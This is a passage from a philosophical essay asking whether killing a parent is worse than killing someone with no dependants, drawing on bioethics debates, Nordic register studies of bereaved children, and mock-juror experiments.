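Harris argued that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life equally, however long that is, and so suffers the same injustice if someone cuts it short. In one of his cases, a friendless widower of seventy and a mother of forty with three young children need the same place on a dialysis programme. Harris granted that many people think the mother should obviously get it, some of them partly because others depend on her or care about her. But according to *The Contested Value of Life* (Holm,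 2024), Harris held that dependants, family, social usefulness and moral worth should not affect how much we value a life when deciding whom to save.

Harris's argument concerns what the two patients stand to lose. Even if they would lose equally, the mother's children would also lose something, and the equal value of the patients' lives does not show that the children's loss doesn't matter. In reply to Harris, Chappell points out in *Against "Saving Lives"* that affirming our equal worth means saying that we must treat each person with the same concern, and the dispute is about what this requires.

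The case for counting the children is clearest when a child's life is at stake. *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016) describes two patients who need the same life-saving treatment, one of whom has a sick child who will die without her care. All three people have an equal interest in not dying, but if we consider only the patients, we give the child's interest no weight. This is awkward for Harris, who according to Holm consistently argued for saving more lives rather than fewer.

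The other patient may still think it unfair that he has no chance. To find out why, du Toit and Millum change the case so that he needs a whole dose of a drug, while the mother and child each need half. The child now benefits directly, but the other patient has the same complaint as before, if he has one at all. So his complaint is about losing to a larger number of people, not about the mother's family ties.

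Applied to killing, the reply is that killing the bereaved man wrongs him as much as it would have before the flood, since he matters just as much. Any wrong to his children would be separate, and after the flood he has no children left to harm.

This reply does not remove every difference in protection. On the invented thresholds used earlier, killing the loner is justified if it saves twenty people, but killing the father is justified only if it saves twenty-two. If killing either man would save twenty-one, an additive account permits killing only the loner. But the same would be true if the father had no children and was standing beside strangers whom the shot would also injure. We would not conclude that the loner mattered less than the other man, because the difference would come from the harm to the strangers.

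Fairness is also a weaker objection in cases of killing than in medicine. Brock, in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, explains the objection using the philosopher John Broome's distinction between claims and other reasons. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to her, but there can also be other reasons to give it to her. Patients with equal needs have equal claims, so it is unfair to choose one because her treatment would benefit third parties. Brock accepts that large enough benefits can outweigh this unfairness. Killing differs because a gunman can respect the claims of both the father and the loner by shooting neither, whereas a hospital with one dialysis machine has to leave someone's claim unmet.

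Brock also has a practical worry that prejudice can easily affect officials' estimates of how much other people need someone. His example is work in the home, which women mostly do and which people tend to undervalue. An official might therefore underestimate what five children lose when their mother dies. This is a reason to be cautious about asking officials to make such estimates, but it does not show that the children's loss is morally irrelevant.

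### Treating people as instruments

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat people as ends, never solely as means. Someone who thinks killing the father is worse because he raises five children may seem to be valuing him as a means to their welfare.

Frances Kamm, who with Brock is one of the best-known defenders of disregarding many benefits to third parties, developed an objection of this kind for medicine. In *Are There Irrelevant Utilities?*, Kamm (1998) asks when we should ignore additional, lesser goods in choosing between equal-sized groups whose lives are at stake. Brock explains her argument with two groups of patients with the same disease. One group is employed and the other is retired, and treating the employed patients would also benefit the economy. Choosing the employed patients for that reason does not treat them solely as means, since they need and want the treatment. Kamm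 objects that it treats the retired patients solely as means, because the only reason they go without treatment is that they are not a means to the economic benefit.

Kamm thinks a doctor may consider some of the benefits that one patient can bring to another. Suppose a doctor can give a drug to either of two dying people, and one of them is a fast runner who could carry a share of it to a third person dying of the same disease. Kamm thinks the doctor may choose the runner for that reason. But if one of the two is instead a surgeon who would save a third person by operating, she thinks it unfair to choose him for his skill. In the first case the third person needs the drug itself, while in the second that person needs the surgeon, and so needs the drug only indirectly.

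On this view, a father's healthy children are like the surgeon's patient, because they need their father but not his medicine. But Kamm draws the distinction because she thinks we should use a resource to achieve the best outcome for which it was specifically designed. Persad and du Toit, in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits*, object that this gives odd results. A company developed thalidomide as a sedative, and researchers later found that it could treat cancer, so Kamm's principle seems to count against using it for cancer patients. Even if the principle is right in medicine, it doesn't apply to a gunman, who has no resource to distribute.

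The charge about treating people solely as means could still apply to killing, even without that principle. In reply, du Toit and Millum describe a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break only because they then produce more clothes. He treats them solely as means, because he doesn't care whether the break is good for them. A doctor who considers the interests of a patient's children would want to save the patient even if he had no children, so she doesn't treat him solely as a means. Du Toit and Millum add that ignoring a child who will die without her mother fails to treat the child as an end in herself.

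On an additive account, the gunman likewise has a decisive reason not to kill the loner, which comes from the loner himself. He has a further reason not to kill the father because the father's children matter for their own sake. Neither reason depends on treating anyone as an instrument.

This reply implies that killing a surgeon whose five patients will die without her is worse than killing an equally healthy shop assistant whom nobody needs, because the patients also matter for their own sake. That seems right when the patients have no one else to operate on them. But a high earner's taxes also benefit people who matter, and few of us want to say that murder is worse when the victim pays more tax. A defender of an additive account can avoid this implication by counting only people to whom the victim owed something in particular. A father owes his children care, and a surgeon owes something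 to the patients she has taken on, but a taxpayer owes no particular stranger his future earnings.

### When a death benefits others

A death can also benefit other people, as when a rich uncle dies and his nieces inherit his money. If other people's losses can make a killing worse, it seems their gains should make it less bad. But hardly anyone thinks a murder is less wrong because the victim left a large estate.

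Such gains could be very common in some circumstances. Greaves (2015), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, notes that the usual methods of putting a monetary value on a premature death ignore its effects on other people. Ignoring them would be reasonable if they were very small compared with the value of the life to the person who lost it, but Greaves argues that the possibility of overpopulation makes this highly questionable. If there are already too many people, even the death of a hermit whom nobody knows could leave others slightly better off.

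Glover counted side-effects as fully relevant to judging an act, so he has no basis for counting bad ones and ignoring good ones. On his view, the nieces' inheritance therefore counts in favour of killing their uncle. His direct objections to killing far outweigh it, so his view correctly implies that no one may kill the uncle. But if the direct objections to two killings are equally strong, and the killings differ only in the inheritance, his view also implies that killing a rich uncle is slightly less wrong than killing a poor one.

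A more troubling case is a victim who depends on someone else. Suppose a disabled man enjoys his life and wants it to continue, and his sister has given up her career to nurse him. She would grieve if he died, but her life would go much better on balance. If the wrongness of a killing depends partly on its net effect on other people, killing this man is less wrong than killing the loner, whose death would relieve nobody. People who need a lot of care would then have less protection than people who need none.

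To avoid this result, an additive account has to count harms to others without counting benefits in the same way. Malicious pleasures are easy to exclude. Brock mentions that many people think a sadist's pleasure in someone's suffering is no reason at all against relieving it, and we might dismiss a neighbour's delight at a murder on the same grounds. But the sister's relief isn't malicious, so it can't be excluded on those grounds.

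A better answer is based on the complaints people have against the killer. Suppose a man breaks a stranger's arm, and as a result someone else wins the tennis match the stranger was due to play. The stranger has as much to complain about as he would if nobody had gained. Similarly, if the gunman wrongs the father's children by killing him, a cousin's inheritance does not reduce that wrong, because it does nothing for the children. Nor does the sister's relief reduce the wrong done to her brother, even if she has no complaint of her own.

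Benefits matter when they go to the people who suffer the loss. If life insurance replaces the father's wages, his children lose less and have a weaker complaint. If he was violent and they are better off without him, they may have no complaint at all. In that case, an additive account gives no reason to think killing him is worse than killing the loner, but it doesn't imply that killing him is better.

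Good effects on other people may also help to justify a killing, as when it saves twenty lives. On this view, they give a strong reason for the act but don't make the wrong to the victim any smaller. Someone who wants to ignore the nieces' inheritance must either reject Hurka's suggestion that we may subtract the good a killer did or explain why an inheritance is the wrong kind of good to subtract.

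An appeal to complaints works only if the children have a complaint of their own. If their suffering makes the killing worse simply because it is suffering, then ending the sister's exhaustion, which is also suffering, counts in favour of killing her brother. So someone who wants to count harms but not benefits has good reason to hold that the gunman *wrongs* the children as well as making them suffer.

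### Mourning for a celebrity

Suppose a gunman kills a singer who has no family, and each of her ten million fans loses the equivalent of one hour's happiness. Together they lose about 1,140 years' worth. On the figures used earlier, the father's five children together lose ten years' worth, and the father himself loses forty. If we add up these losses, the fans' loss makes the singer's murder more than twenty times as bad as the father's. Even if each fan lost only a minute's happiness, their combined loss would be about nineteen years' worth, nearly twice the children's.

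One way to avoid this is to deny that different people's losses add up. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses someone who owns a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, the owner should save the five. Taurek disagrees, and says that if all six were strangers to him he would flip a coin.

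Taurek asks what the phrase "other things being equal" is meant to exclude. It might exclude what he calls "special facts" about the people in danger. For example, David might be about to discover a wonder drug or negotiate a lasting peace, or the five might be people whom nobody loves. Those who want to save the greater number think such facts could make David's death much worse than usual, or the deaths of the five less bad.

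Taurek does not think one of these outcomes is simply worse than the other. David's death would be worse for David and for those who "love or need" him, while the deaths of the five would be worse for each of them and for the people attached to them or dependent on them. But nobody suffers all of these losses together. Taurek compares this to a crowd of people with minor headaches, in which nobody has a migraine no matter how large the crowd is.

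Taurek was writing about whom to save, but the same reasoning would solve the problem of the singer. The fans would not outweigh the children, because no fan loses as much as the father's youngest daughter and the number of fans makes no difference. But the number of children makes no difference either, so the view also gives up the father-of-five intuition. It implies that killing a father of five is no worse than killing a father of one, and perhaps no worse than killing the loner, since the greatest loss anyone suffers in either case is the loss of a life.

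Kamm's approach to numbers is less drastic. In Brock's very rough summary, fairness requires us to balance people whose interests are equal and opposed, and anyone left over on one side may then decide the matter. If we balance the father against the loner, the five children are left over. Their lives are not at stake, but Kamm concludes that we should not always disregard lesser goods. So the children might make killing the father worse even if we don't add their losses to his.

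If the two victims count equally, comparing the father's killing with the singer's still means weighing five bereaved children against ten million disappointed fans. Holm suggests that we might refuse to let any number of trivial harms, such as minor headaches, outweigh a life, though he thinks we cannot refuse to add up non-trivial harms. If we apply a similar limit here, an hour's sadness is too trivial to weigh against losing a father, however many people feel it.

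The limit helps less when the fans' grief is serious. Suppose a thousand devoted fans each lose a month of happiness. Few people would call that trivial, and together they lose more than eighty years' worth. A stricter limit could count a loss only if it is large enough compared with the greater loss on the other side. But each child loses two years' worth of happiness, only a twentieth of what a forty-year-old victim loses. If the limit allows a loss of that size to be weighed against a life, it must also count the losses of fans who each lose six weeks of happiness, since six weeks is more than a twentieth of two years.

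Another option is to count dependence and ignore popularity. The fans do not depend on the singer, so their sadness would not make her murder worse. This fits the equal wrongness thesis, which also ignores popularity. A person could still have any number of dependants, since a whole town might rely on one factory owner for its wages. But his workers can look for other jobs, whereas a child cannot replace her father in the same way.

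However, when someone murders a student of twenty, her parents may grieve for the rest of their lives, although they never relied on her. Counting only dependence has the unattractive consequence that their grief adds nothing to the wrong. It seems better to count close relationships as well, in which people know each other and share much of their lives. This includes the student's parents and the adored uncle's family, but leaves out fans who never met the singer. It also limits how many people count, because nobody has time for more than a limited number of close relationships. Popularity would still make some difference, though a much smaller one, because a sociable man would leave more close friends behind than a shy one.

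### Which accounts the arguments damage

The arguments about unequal protection and about treating people as instruments are serious objections only to others-based accounts. The replies to them work only if killing gravely wrongs the victim, and does so equally whether or not anyone needs him. If killing is wrong mainly because of what other people lose, the man whose family drowned in the flood lost most of his protection when they died. On an additive account, he is still fully protected for his own sake, and killing him is at most somewhat easier to justify than killing a father.

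The arguments about beneficial side-effects and popularity are even stronger objections to others-based accounts. If the victim's own interests have little or no weight, a large inheritance could make it right to kill an unloved uncle. But the arguments also apply to an additive account on which other people's suffering matters simply as suffering. Someone who holds that view has to count the exhausted sister's relief in favour of killing her brother, and needs some limit on adding up the sadness of strangers.

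An additive account can avoid most of this problem if it counts only wrongs to dependants and to people who shared the victim's life. But it must then give no weight to some real grief, such as the grief of the neighbour who was fond of the uncle from a distance.

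## How much a parent's death harms the children

The additive argument assumes that killing a father seriously harms his children. Researchers cannot test this by experiment, but in the Nordic countries they can use each resident's personal identity number to link a parent's death to the child's later health, schooling and income. They can follow nearly everyone for decades, including people who would not answer a questionnaire.

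### What happens to bereaved children

Li, Vestergaard and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality after Parental Death in Childhood*, followed 7.3 million people born in Denmark, Sweden and Finland, some for as long as 42 years. Of these, 189,094 lost a parent between the ages of six months and eighteen years. Their death rate was 50 per cent higher than that of the others, after allowing for age, sex and family background. Losing a father raised the rate about as much as losing a mother. Deaths from disease, accidents and suicide all rose, and the difference lasted for more than twenty years.

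Few young people die, so even a 50 per cent increase in mortality means few extra deaths. Each year about 63 of every 100,000 bereaved people died, compared with 29 of every 100,000 others. Part of that gap is due to age, since the bereaved were older on average during the years when they counted as bereaved. If the adjusted figure of 50 per cent is right, about 21 of the 63 deaths were extra. Five bereaved children followed for twenty years would then have about a 2 per cent chance, between them, of one extra death. Li and colleagues call the extra deaths "only the tip of the iceberg", since whatever kills a few of these children probably harms many more.

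Mental illness is also more common after a parent's death. Bjørndal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Resilience and Risk of Psychiatric Disorders After Childhood Bereavement*, used the records of 1.73 million Swedish conscripts, almost all of them men. Among the 16,247 who had lost a parent in childhood, 16.6 per cent were diagnosed with depression, anxiety, a substance use disorder or a stress-related disorder over a typical follow-up of about nineteen years, compared with 12.0 per cent of matched conscripts. These figures exclude anyone who already had a diagnosis at conscription, at about eighteen, and the association was stronger for disorders that began earlier. In Australia, Curtin University reported in 2026 that 28.8 per cent of children with a dead parent had a mental disorder, compared with 13.7 per cent of other children. The figure was 20.2 per cent for children whose parents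 had separated.

Bereaved children also do worse at school and at work. Liu, Grotta and colleagues (2022), in *School Outcomes Among Children Following Death of a Parent*, studied 908,064 children born in Sweden in the 1990s. Of those who lost a parent before they were seventeen, 15.8 per cent failed to qualify for upper secondary education, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. In Finland, Böckerman, Haapanen and Jepsen (2023), in *Early parental death and its association with children's mental and economic well-being*, looked at people in their late twenties who had lost their fathers before turning 21. Compared with people of the same sex from similar families, the men earned 16.4 per cent less and the women earned 10.9 per cent less. People who had lost either parent early had about half a year less schooling.

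Most bereaved children avoid these outcomes. About five in six of the Swedish children qualified for upper secondary education, and about the same share of the bereaved conscripts received no diagnosis. They may still have grieved for years in ways that a hospital register would not show.

A parent's death can also harm grown children. According to the University of Oxford's *Losing a parent in adulthood can affect earnings for years*, the economist Mathias Fjællegaard Jensen found that people's earnings fell persistently after a parent died, especially among women with young children, and that their mental health showed signs of worsening. So if a seventy-year-old is murdered, his self-supporting children may lose earnings as well as his company, and their mental health may suffer.

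### Bereavement or family background

Families in which a parent dies young often already had problems, such as poverty, heavy drinking or mental illness, that can both shorten a parent's life and damage a child's prospects. Some bereaved children would therefore have done badly even if the parent had lived. A simple comparison of bereaved children with others mixes the effects of the death with those of the earlier problems, which researchers call *confounding*. This matters for the moral argument because a killer is responsible only for the harm that the death causes.

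Among Swedish conscripts, family background accounted for much of the link between losing a parent and psychiatric illness. Of those who had lost a parent, 27.6 per cent had a parent or sibling with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.1 per cent of the matched group. Before Bjørndal and colleagues adjusted for family background, the bereaved conscripts received psychiatric diagnoses at a rate 41 per cent higher than the matched group. Adjusting for the parents' education, the family's income and its psychiatric history reduced the difference to 16 per cent. Also adjusting for the conscripts' own fitness and cognitive ability reduced it to 14 per cent, but this may remove some of the real harm from the estimate, because the army measured both after the parent had died.

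Delalic, Wörn and Reme (2025), in *Early parental death and being not in education, employment, or training*, compared causes of parental death by counting the years 574,229 Norwegians spent out of work, education and training between the ages of 22 and 29. Drug-related deaths were far more common among parents without a university education, while cancer deaths were equally common among parents with and without one. People who had lost a parent to drugs spent 136 per cent more years out of work and education than people who had lost neither parent. After a death from cancer, the increase was only 19 per cent. In families without a university-educated parent, the increase after a cancer death was about two and a half months over the eight years.

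The cancer figure is probably the better guide to the effect of the death itself, since cancer is less closely tied to how a family was living. But it may understate the effect of a murder, because families usually have some time to prepare for a death from cancer and have none before a shooting.

Studying sudden deaths reduces confounding in a different way, because it excludes long illnesses that may harm a child's schooling before the parent dies. Burrell, Mehlum and Qin (2020), in *Educational attainment in offspring bereaved by sudden parental death from external causes*, studied 373,104 Norwegians, of whom 3,692 had lost a parent to an accident, suicide or homicide before they were eighteen. Of these, 56.3 per cent completed high school, compared with 67.2 per cent of the others. Among those who lost a parent to a transport accident, the figure was 57.6 per cent. However, Burrell and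 colleagues did not adjust for the parents' education, and Delalic and colleagues found that fatal injuries were more common among less educated parents, so poverty may explain part of the gap.

Comparing children from the same family is the best way to hold family background fixed. Liu and colleagues compared 10,934 children who lost a parent before they were seventeen with their older siblings, who had finished compulsory school before the death, so it could not have affected their final grades. In the whole population, bereaved children's grades were 0.19 standard deviations lower than other children's, after adjustment for family background. Between siblings, the gap was only 0.06 standard deviations. The younger siblings' risk of failing to qualify for upper secondary education was 7 per cent higher, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true difference could easily be zero.

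Family background seems to explain about two thirds of the gap in grades. The sibling comparison can miss some harm, though. If the father was ill for years, his illness may have lowered the older child's grades too, which would make the harm from his death look smaller. Grades also don't measure unhappiness, and a girl who keeps hers up may still be desperately unhappy.

The harm to the children also depends on the surviving parent's mental health. *Parental death and initiation of antidepressant treatment in surviving children and youth*, a study of national registers, reports that children whose father died were 26 per cent more likely than other children to start taking antidepressants if their mother had never had psychiatric care, and more than twice as likely if she had. When the surviving parent did not become depressed or anxious after the death, the children had no extra risk from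 the fourth year onwards.

### Children whose parent was killed

Most of the parents in these studies died of illness, accidents or suicide. The largest study focused on killings covers only children whose father killed their mother. *Killing the Mother of One's Child* (Lysell, Dahlin and colleagues, 2016) identified 261 such killings in Sweden between 1973 and 2009, which left 494 surviving children. Of these, 308 were under eighteen, and their average age was between eight and nine.

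Hospitals later diagnosed a mental disorder in 13.0 per cent of the younger group, compared with 2.1 per cent of children of the same age and sex in the general population. They treated 6.5 per cent of the group for self-harm, compared with 1.1 per cent, and 6.8 per cent were convicted of a violent crime, compared with 2.4 per cent. After allowing for earlier disorders in the children and their parents, Lysell and colleagues estimated that the risk of a major mental disorder was 5.7 times the usual level. None of the younger children died by suicide during the study, but five of the 186 who were already adults did (2.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent).

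*Children's perspectives on life and well-being after parental intimate partner homicide* points out that these children also lose the other parent, who is in prison, on the run or dead, and often their home and sometimes their school and friends. Many have seen the killing or its aftermath. In the father-of-five case, a stranger shoots the father and the children may still have their mother and their home, so the Swedish figures probably overstate the harm to his children.

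In *Childhood Mortality by Parental Cause of Death*, McCabe, Kcomt and colleagues (2026) counted 45 deaths among children in Michigan between 2009 and 2023 after 4,243 bereavements by any kind of homicide, or 106 per 10,000. The figure was 66 per 10,000 after a parent's suicide and 37 after a drug-related death. They compare these figures with a death rate of 5.22 per 10,000 for all children in the state, but that appears to be a rate for a single year, while the other figures add up deaths over as many as fifteen years. If so, the twentyfold difference between the homicide figure and the statewide rate overstates the increase in risk. McCabe and colleagues also did not establish how the children died. Some may have died in the same attack as the parent, as did 32 Swedish children whom Lysell and colleagues left out of their study.

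### A worked comparison

Registers count diagnoses, grades and deaths, and none of these measures how much well-being a child loses. To compare the children's loss with their father's, we have to assume some figures. Every figure in this list is an assumption:

- The father is 40 and loses 40 good years.
- Each of his five children loses 5 per cent of their well-being for 60 years. That equals 3 good years per child, or 15 in all.
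- His wife loses 10 per cent of her well-being for 40 years, which equals 4 good years.
- A childless man of 40 also loses 40 good years, and nobody else loses anything.
- A childless person of 20 loses 60 good years, and again nobody else loses anything.
- A good year counts equally whoever loses it.

The 3 years per child replace the 2 assumed in earlier examples. In the table, *W* is the basic wrong of killing a person, which is the same for every victim under a theory of equal respect.

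| How we measure the wrong | Father of five, aged 40 | Childless man, aged 40 | Childless person, aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to others only | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| All harm, including the victim's | 59 | 40 | 60 |
| Equal respect, plus harm to others | *W* + 19 | *W* | *W* |

If only harm to others counts, killing the childless man counts as zero harm, the same problem familiar from the hermit case. If all harm counts, killing the father is almost 50% worse than killing the childless man, but killing the childless 20-year-old is slightly worse than killing either man. Someone who thinks killing the father is clearly worst therefore cannot be relying on total harm, unless they think the family loses more than assumed here.

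The ranking of the father and the 20-year-old depends heavily on the assumption that each child loses 5 per cent. If each child loses only 2.5 per cent, the family's loss falls from 19 years to 11.5, and the total loss from killing the father falls to 51.5 years, well below the 20-year-old's 60. If each child loses 10 per cent, the family loses 34 years and the total rises to 74, about what a six-year-old with a life expectancy of 80 would lose. In every version, killing the father remains worse than killing the childless man of the same age.

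Early death accounts for only a small part of the assumed loss of 5 per cent for 60 years, which comes to 3 years per child. If bereavement causes all of the 21 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year, and the excess stays the same for 60 years, each child loses on average about 0.4 of a year by dying early. The other 2.6 years would have to come from living less happily. This does not require lifelong grief, since a child who loses 30 per cent of her well-being for ten years and then recovers completely also loses 3 years. The five children also need not suffer equally. The total is still 15 years if four recover quickly and the fifth loses a quarter of her well-being for 60 years. That may be closer to the register data, in which most bereaved children avoid the worst outcomes and a minority do very badly. But 5 per cent could be too high for many families, given the small gap between siblings'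 grades and the recovery of children whose surviving parent stays well.

On the equal-respect view, how much the family's 19 years matter depends on the size of *W*. Hurka's illustrative threshold is twenty lives saved. If each of the twenty would gain 40 good years, and we ignore their families, *W* weighs as much as 800 good years. Adding the family's 19 raises the threshold for killing the father from twenty lives to about twenty and a half. But the killer may also wrong the wife and children, and a year of wrongful harm to them may weigh twenty times as much as a year of benefit to someone else, as it does for the victim. If so, the threshold rises to between twenty-nine and thirty lives. Halving or doubling the 5 per cent changes the first estimate only to 20.3 or 20.9 lives, but it changes the second to about 26 or 37.

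## Experiments on how people judge killings

Dworkin and Ewin both made claims about what most people believe. A psychologist could test these claims quite cheaply by describing the shooting of the father to one group of people and the shooting of the loner to another, then asking each group how wrong the shooting was. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this. Instead, psychologists have varied the victim's age, asked mock jurors to put a price on a death, and told mock jurors how badly a murder hurt the victim's relatives.

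Most of these experiments measured something other than wrongness. Someone who thinks killing the father and killing the loner are equally wrong could still consider the father's death more tragic, as it would be even if lightning had killed both men and nobody had done wrong. They could also award more compensation to the father's family than to the loner's distant heirs, because the family would need it more. They might give the father's killer a longer prison sentence because of the killer's motive, or to comfort the children.

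### A right not to be killed and a right to be saved

Goodwin and Landy (2014), in *Valuing different human lives*, came closest to asking about killing itself. They noticed that people readily say all human lives have equal value, yet often put the young before the old when not everyone can live. To reconcile these attitudes, they distinguished in their first three studies between negative rights, which are rights not to have others do something to you, such as kill you, and positive rights, which are rights to others' help.

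Age had a large effect on whom participants would save and whose death they found more tragic. It had less effect on how they judged people's right not to be harmed or killed, though even there they did not treat people of different ages as completely equal.

So Dworkin seems to have been roughly right about the victim's age. The difference between participants' judgments of killing and saving also roughly fits McMahan's view of the young and old villagers, though participants stopped slightly short of the full equality he defends.

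These studies varied the victim's age, so they do not show whether people think killing him is worse if he has children. Questions about rights also cannot distinguish people who hold an additive account from people who think the children make no difference, because both would say that the father and the loner have exactly the same right not to be killed.

### Why people save a ten-year-old before a baby

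In a hypothetical flu pandemic, a doctor has one dose of the only drug that works and three acutely ill patients: a baby, a ten-year-old and a thirty-five-year-old. Landy told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that most people would save the ten-year-old. The preference peaked for children between nine and twelve. According to Landy, the accepted view in bioethics was that people would save whoever had the most years left to live, which would mean saving the baby.

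In their fourth study, Goodwin and Landy had participants think aloud as they decided. Three considerations seemed to favour the older child: people had invested more in her life, her social relations were better developed, and she understood death better. Three further studies tested these considerations separately, and each consideration affected how much participants valued a life. The last two studies used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect occurs through another. Participants valued older children above younger ones mainly because the older children had more meaningful social relations.

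Mediation analysis alone can mislead. For example, participants may have found it easier to imagine an older child, and therefore rated both her relationships and her life more highly. The earlier studies reduce this worry because they tested the effect of social relations directly.

This is the best experimental evidence that people value a life more when it is tied to other lives. It does not directly test the "father of five" intuition, because a ten-year-old has friends and relatives but no dependants. At most, it shows that attachments matter. It may not even show that participants cared about other people's loss. Friendships also matter to the child who has them, so a participant could have preferred the ten-year-old by thinking only about what each child would lose. Other people's grief would not clearly be a reason to prefer the ten-year-old anyway, since the parents of a dead baby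 can be just as heartbroken.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by describing a child whose family adores him but who recognises none of them because of brain damage. If participants still valued his life more because of his family, they would be giving weight to the family's attachment for the family's sake. Even then, the result would be about the value of a life or whom to save, not how wrong it is to kill someone.

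### Choosing whom to sacrifice

In other experiments, participants choose a victim. In *Choosing victims*, Białek, Fugelsang and Friedman (2018) asked people in the United States to imagine being NATO generals. A tank is approaching a building where three Latvian soldiers are trapped, and the general can save them only by sending either a Latvian or an Estonian soldier on a suicide mission.

Participants leaned towards sending the Latvian when the trapped soldiers were Latvian, and the Estonian when they were Estonian. In a second experiment, the soldiers differed in their month of birth, and participants had no preference for sacrificing someone born in the same month as the soldiers he would save. In a third, the preference for a fellow national disappeared when the three soldiers had already died and the mission could only finish their work. Białek and colleagues concluded that people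 see members of a nation as interchangeable when trading some lives for others.

These participants had to choose someone, and shared nationality made one choice feel more fitting. They presumably did not think that a Latvian's right to life grew weaker whenever other Latvians were in danger. People who would send a runaway train towards the loner may likewise choose him only because they have to choose someone.

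A forced choice can also make a tiny difference look large. When the soldiers in the first experiment differed in age instead of nationality, participants preferred to sacrifice a 23-year-old rather than a 21-year-old, whatever the ages of the men he would save. The age gap was small, but participants had little else to base their choice on. Similarly, if every participant chose to sacrifice a loner rather than a father, they might all think killing the father is far worse, or they might all think the killings about equally wrong and use his children to break the tie.

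People's choices about whom to save also don't depend only on who has behaved well. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Keren and Teigen in which two people were critically injured in a car accident and only one could survive. Participants favoured saving a young person who had caused the accident over an older person who was its victim. Since the young person was at fault, their choice must have reflected something other than good behaviour, probably the years the young person had left.

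The wording of the question also affects such choices. In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 253 children aged five to ten, and their mothers, a series of choices between two people who differed in age and sex. Asking whom to leave behind instead of whom to save changed how strongly they preferred the younger person, even though saving one person meant leaving the other behind.

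People sometimes mention the victim's relationships without prompting. In *All things equal*, researchers interviewed experts on self-driving cars about whom a car should hit if it could not avoid everyone. One expert asked "would somebody miss them or not?", but treated this as part of the person's value to society. The expert thus combined attachment, usefulness and achievement, which an additive account has good reason to keep separate.

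Choices about whom to save are different when the people in danger are the participant's own relatives. Dolan (2019), writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, reports a study in which most people said they would save their child rather than their partner. A mother who makes this choice is showing partiality towards her child, but she need not think that a stranger who killed her husband would do something less wrong than one who killed her child.

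### Putting a price on a death

When someone's negligence causes a death, the victim's relatives can often sue for economic damages, which cover losses such as the victim's wages, and non-economic damages, which cover losses such as the victim's companionship. *Matters of Life and Death* (Lenton, 2007) reports two experiments in which mock jurors set both amounts for a man's death. The experiments varied the man's race, age and socioeconomic status, and whether he was a parent.

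Race made no difference to the awards. Age, socioeconomic status and parenthood consistently affected the economic awards, but only parenthood consistently affected the non-economic ones. Participants in the second experiment said which of these traits ought to matter, and the awards closely matched their answers. So they seem to have been applying a view about fairness, not just reacting to the word "father".

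The non-economic result is especially relevant because lost wages cannot explain it. Mock jurors apparently thought that whether a man had children affected how great a loss his death was, even apart from money. But damages are meant to compensate people for a loss, and everyone in the philosophical dispute agrees that the children have lost something. Ewin could support a large award to the father's family and still hold that killing the loner was just as wrong. The deaths in these cases also came from carelessness, and two drivers who make the same mistake may owe very different sums because only one of them hit a parent.

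Goodman, Loftus and colleagues, in *Money, Sex, and Death*, investigated why real and mock juries tend to award substantially more in damages when the dead person is a man. Jurors might think that women's lives are worth less, that a widow needs more money than a widower, or that a man would have gone on earning for longer, and several of these reasons could apply at once. Only the first concerns the value of the victim, and one cannot tell from the size of the award which reasons jurors had. Similarly, if mock jurors award more for a father's death, they may be thinking about his worth, his wages or his children's needs.

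In principle, a civil jury decides whether the defendant is liable and then, separately, how much he should pay. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes experiments by Greene and colleagues in which the severity of an injury influenced whether mock jurors held the defendant liable, and how reprehensible his conduct was influenced the damages they awarded. Other research has found that people generally hold a defendant more responsible when the injury is worse.

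This complicates any experiment on the father of five. If participants held the father's killer more responsible than the loner's, they might believe that harm to children makes an act worse. Or they might be so upset that they judge everything about the killer more harshly, even things unrelated to the children's loss.

### What relatives tell a jury

In many American criminal cases, the victim or the victim's relatives can describe how the crime has affected them. Psychologists have used these *victim impact statements* in many experiments with mock jurors. In the experiments about murder, the killing stays the same while the relatives' account of their loss changes, so these experiments come closest to varying the side-effects of a killing.

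In *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions*, Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues (2024) gave 181 people a summary of a trial in which a jury had already convicted a man of murder. Participants then read statements from the victim's fiancée and father. In the mild version, the fiancée mentioned that the couple had planned to marry, and the father said he was devastated and struggling to keep up at work. In the severe version, the fiancée described how the murder had destroyed her future, and the father described the damage to his and his wife's work and mental health and said he would never get over it.

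Participants rated how much the killer was at fault, to blame and responsible, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.31 after the severe statements and 6.05 after the mild ones. Participants also chose between a death sentence and life in prison without parole. Of the 180 who answered, 47 chose death, and the severity of the statements made no detectable difference to their choice.

Participants judged the killer slightly more harshly when the harm to the family was greater, but his sentence did not change. A participant who thinks the family's suffering makes the murder a little worse may still favour life imprisonment over execution. With about ninety people reading each version, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect on sentences. In a later experiment, Skorinko and colleagues did find more death sentences after severe statements than after mild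 ones.

Their robbery experiment is a reason to be careful with the ratings of blame. This time the victim survived a shooting and made the statement, and the 233 participants first decided whether the defendant was guilty. Of those who gave a verdict, 46 per cent found him guilty after a severe statement, compared with 27 per cent after a mild one. Participants who read the severe statement also thought him more likely to commit a similar crime again. But the victim's continuing pain and interrupted medical career are hardly evidence that the defendant was the robber. If a description of suffering can affect people's judgment of who committed a crime, it can presumably also raise their ratings of blame for reasons they would not defend.

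Other experiments have found mixed effects on punishment. In a review by Kunst and colleagues, summarised by Skorinko and colleagues, victim impact statements led to harsher sentences in five of the seven experiments on non-capital sentencing. They led to more death sentences in only seven of the review's 24 death penalty experiments, and the other 17 found no effect. *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* likewise reports that such statements had little influence in a capital case, while the strength of the evidence and the mock jurors' view of the defendant strongly predicted the sentence.

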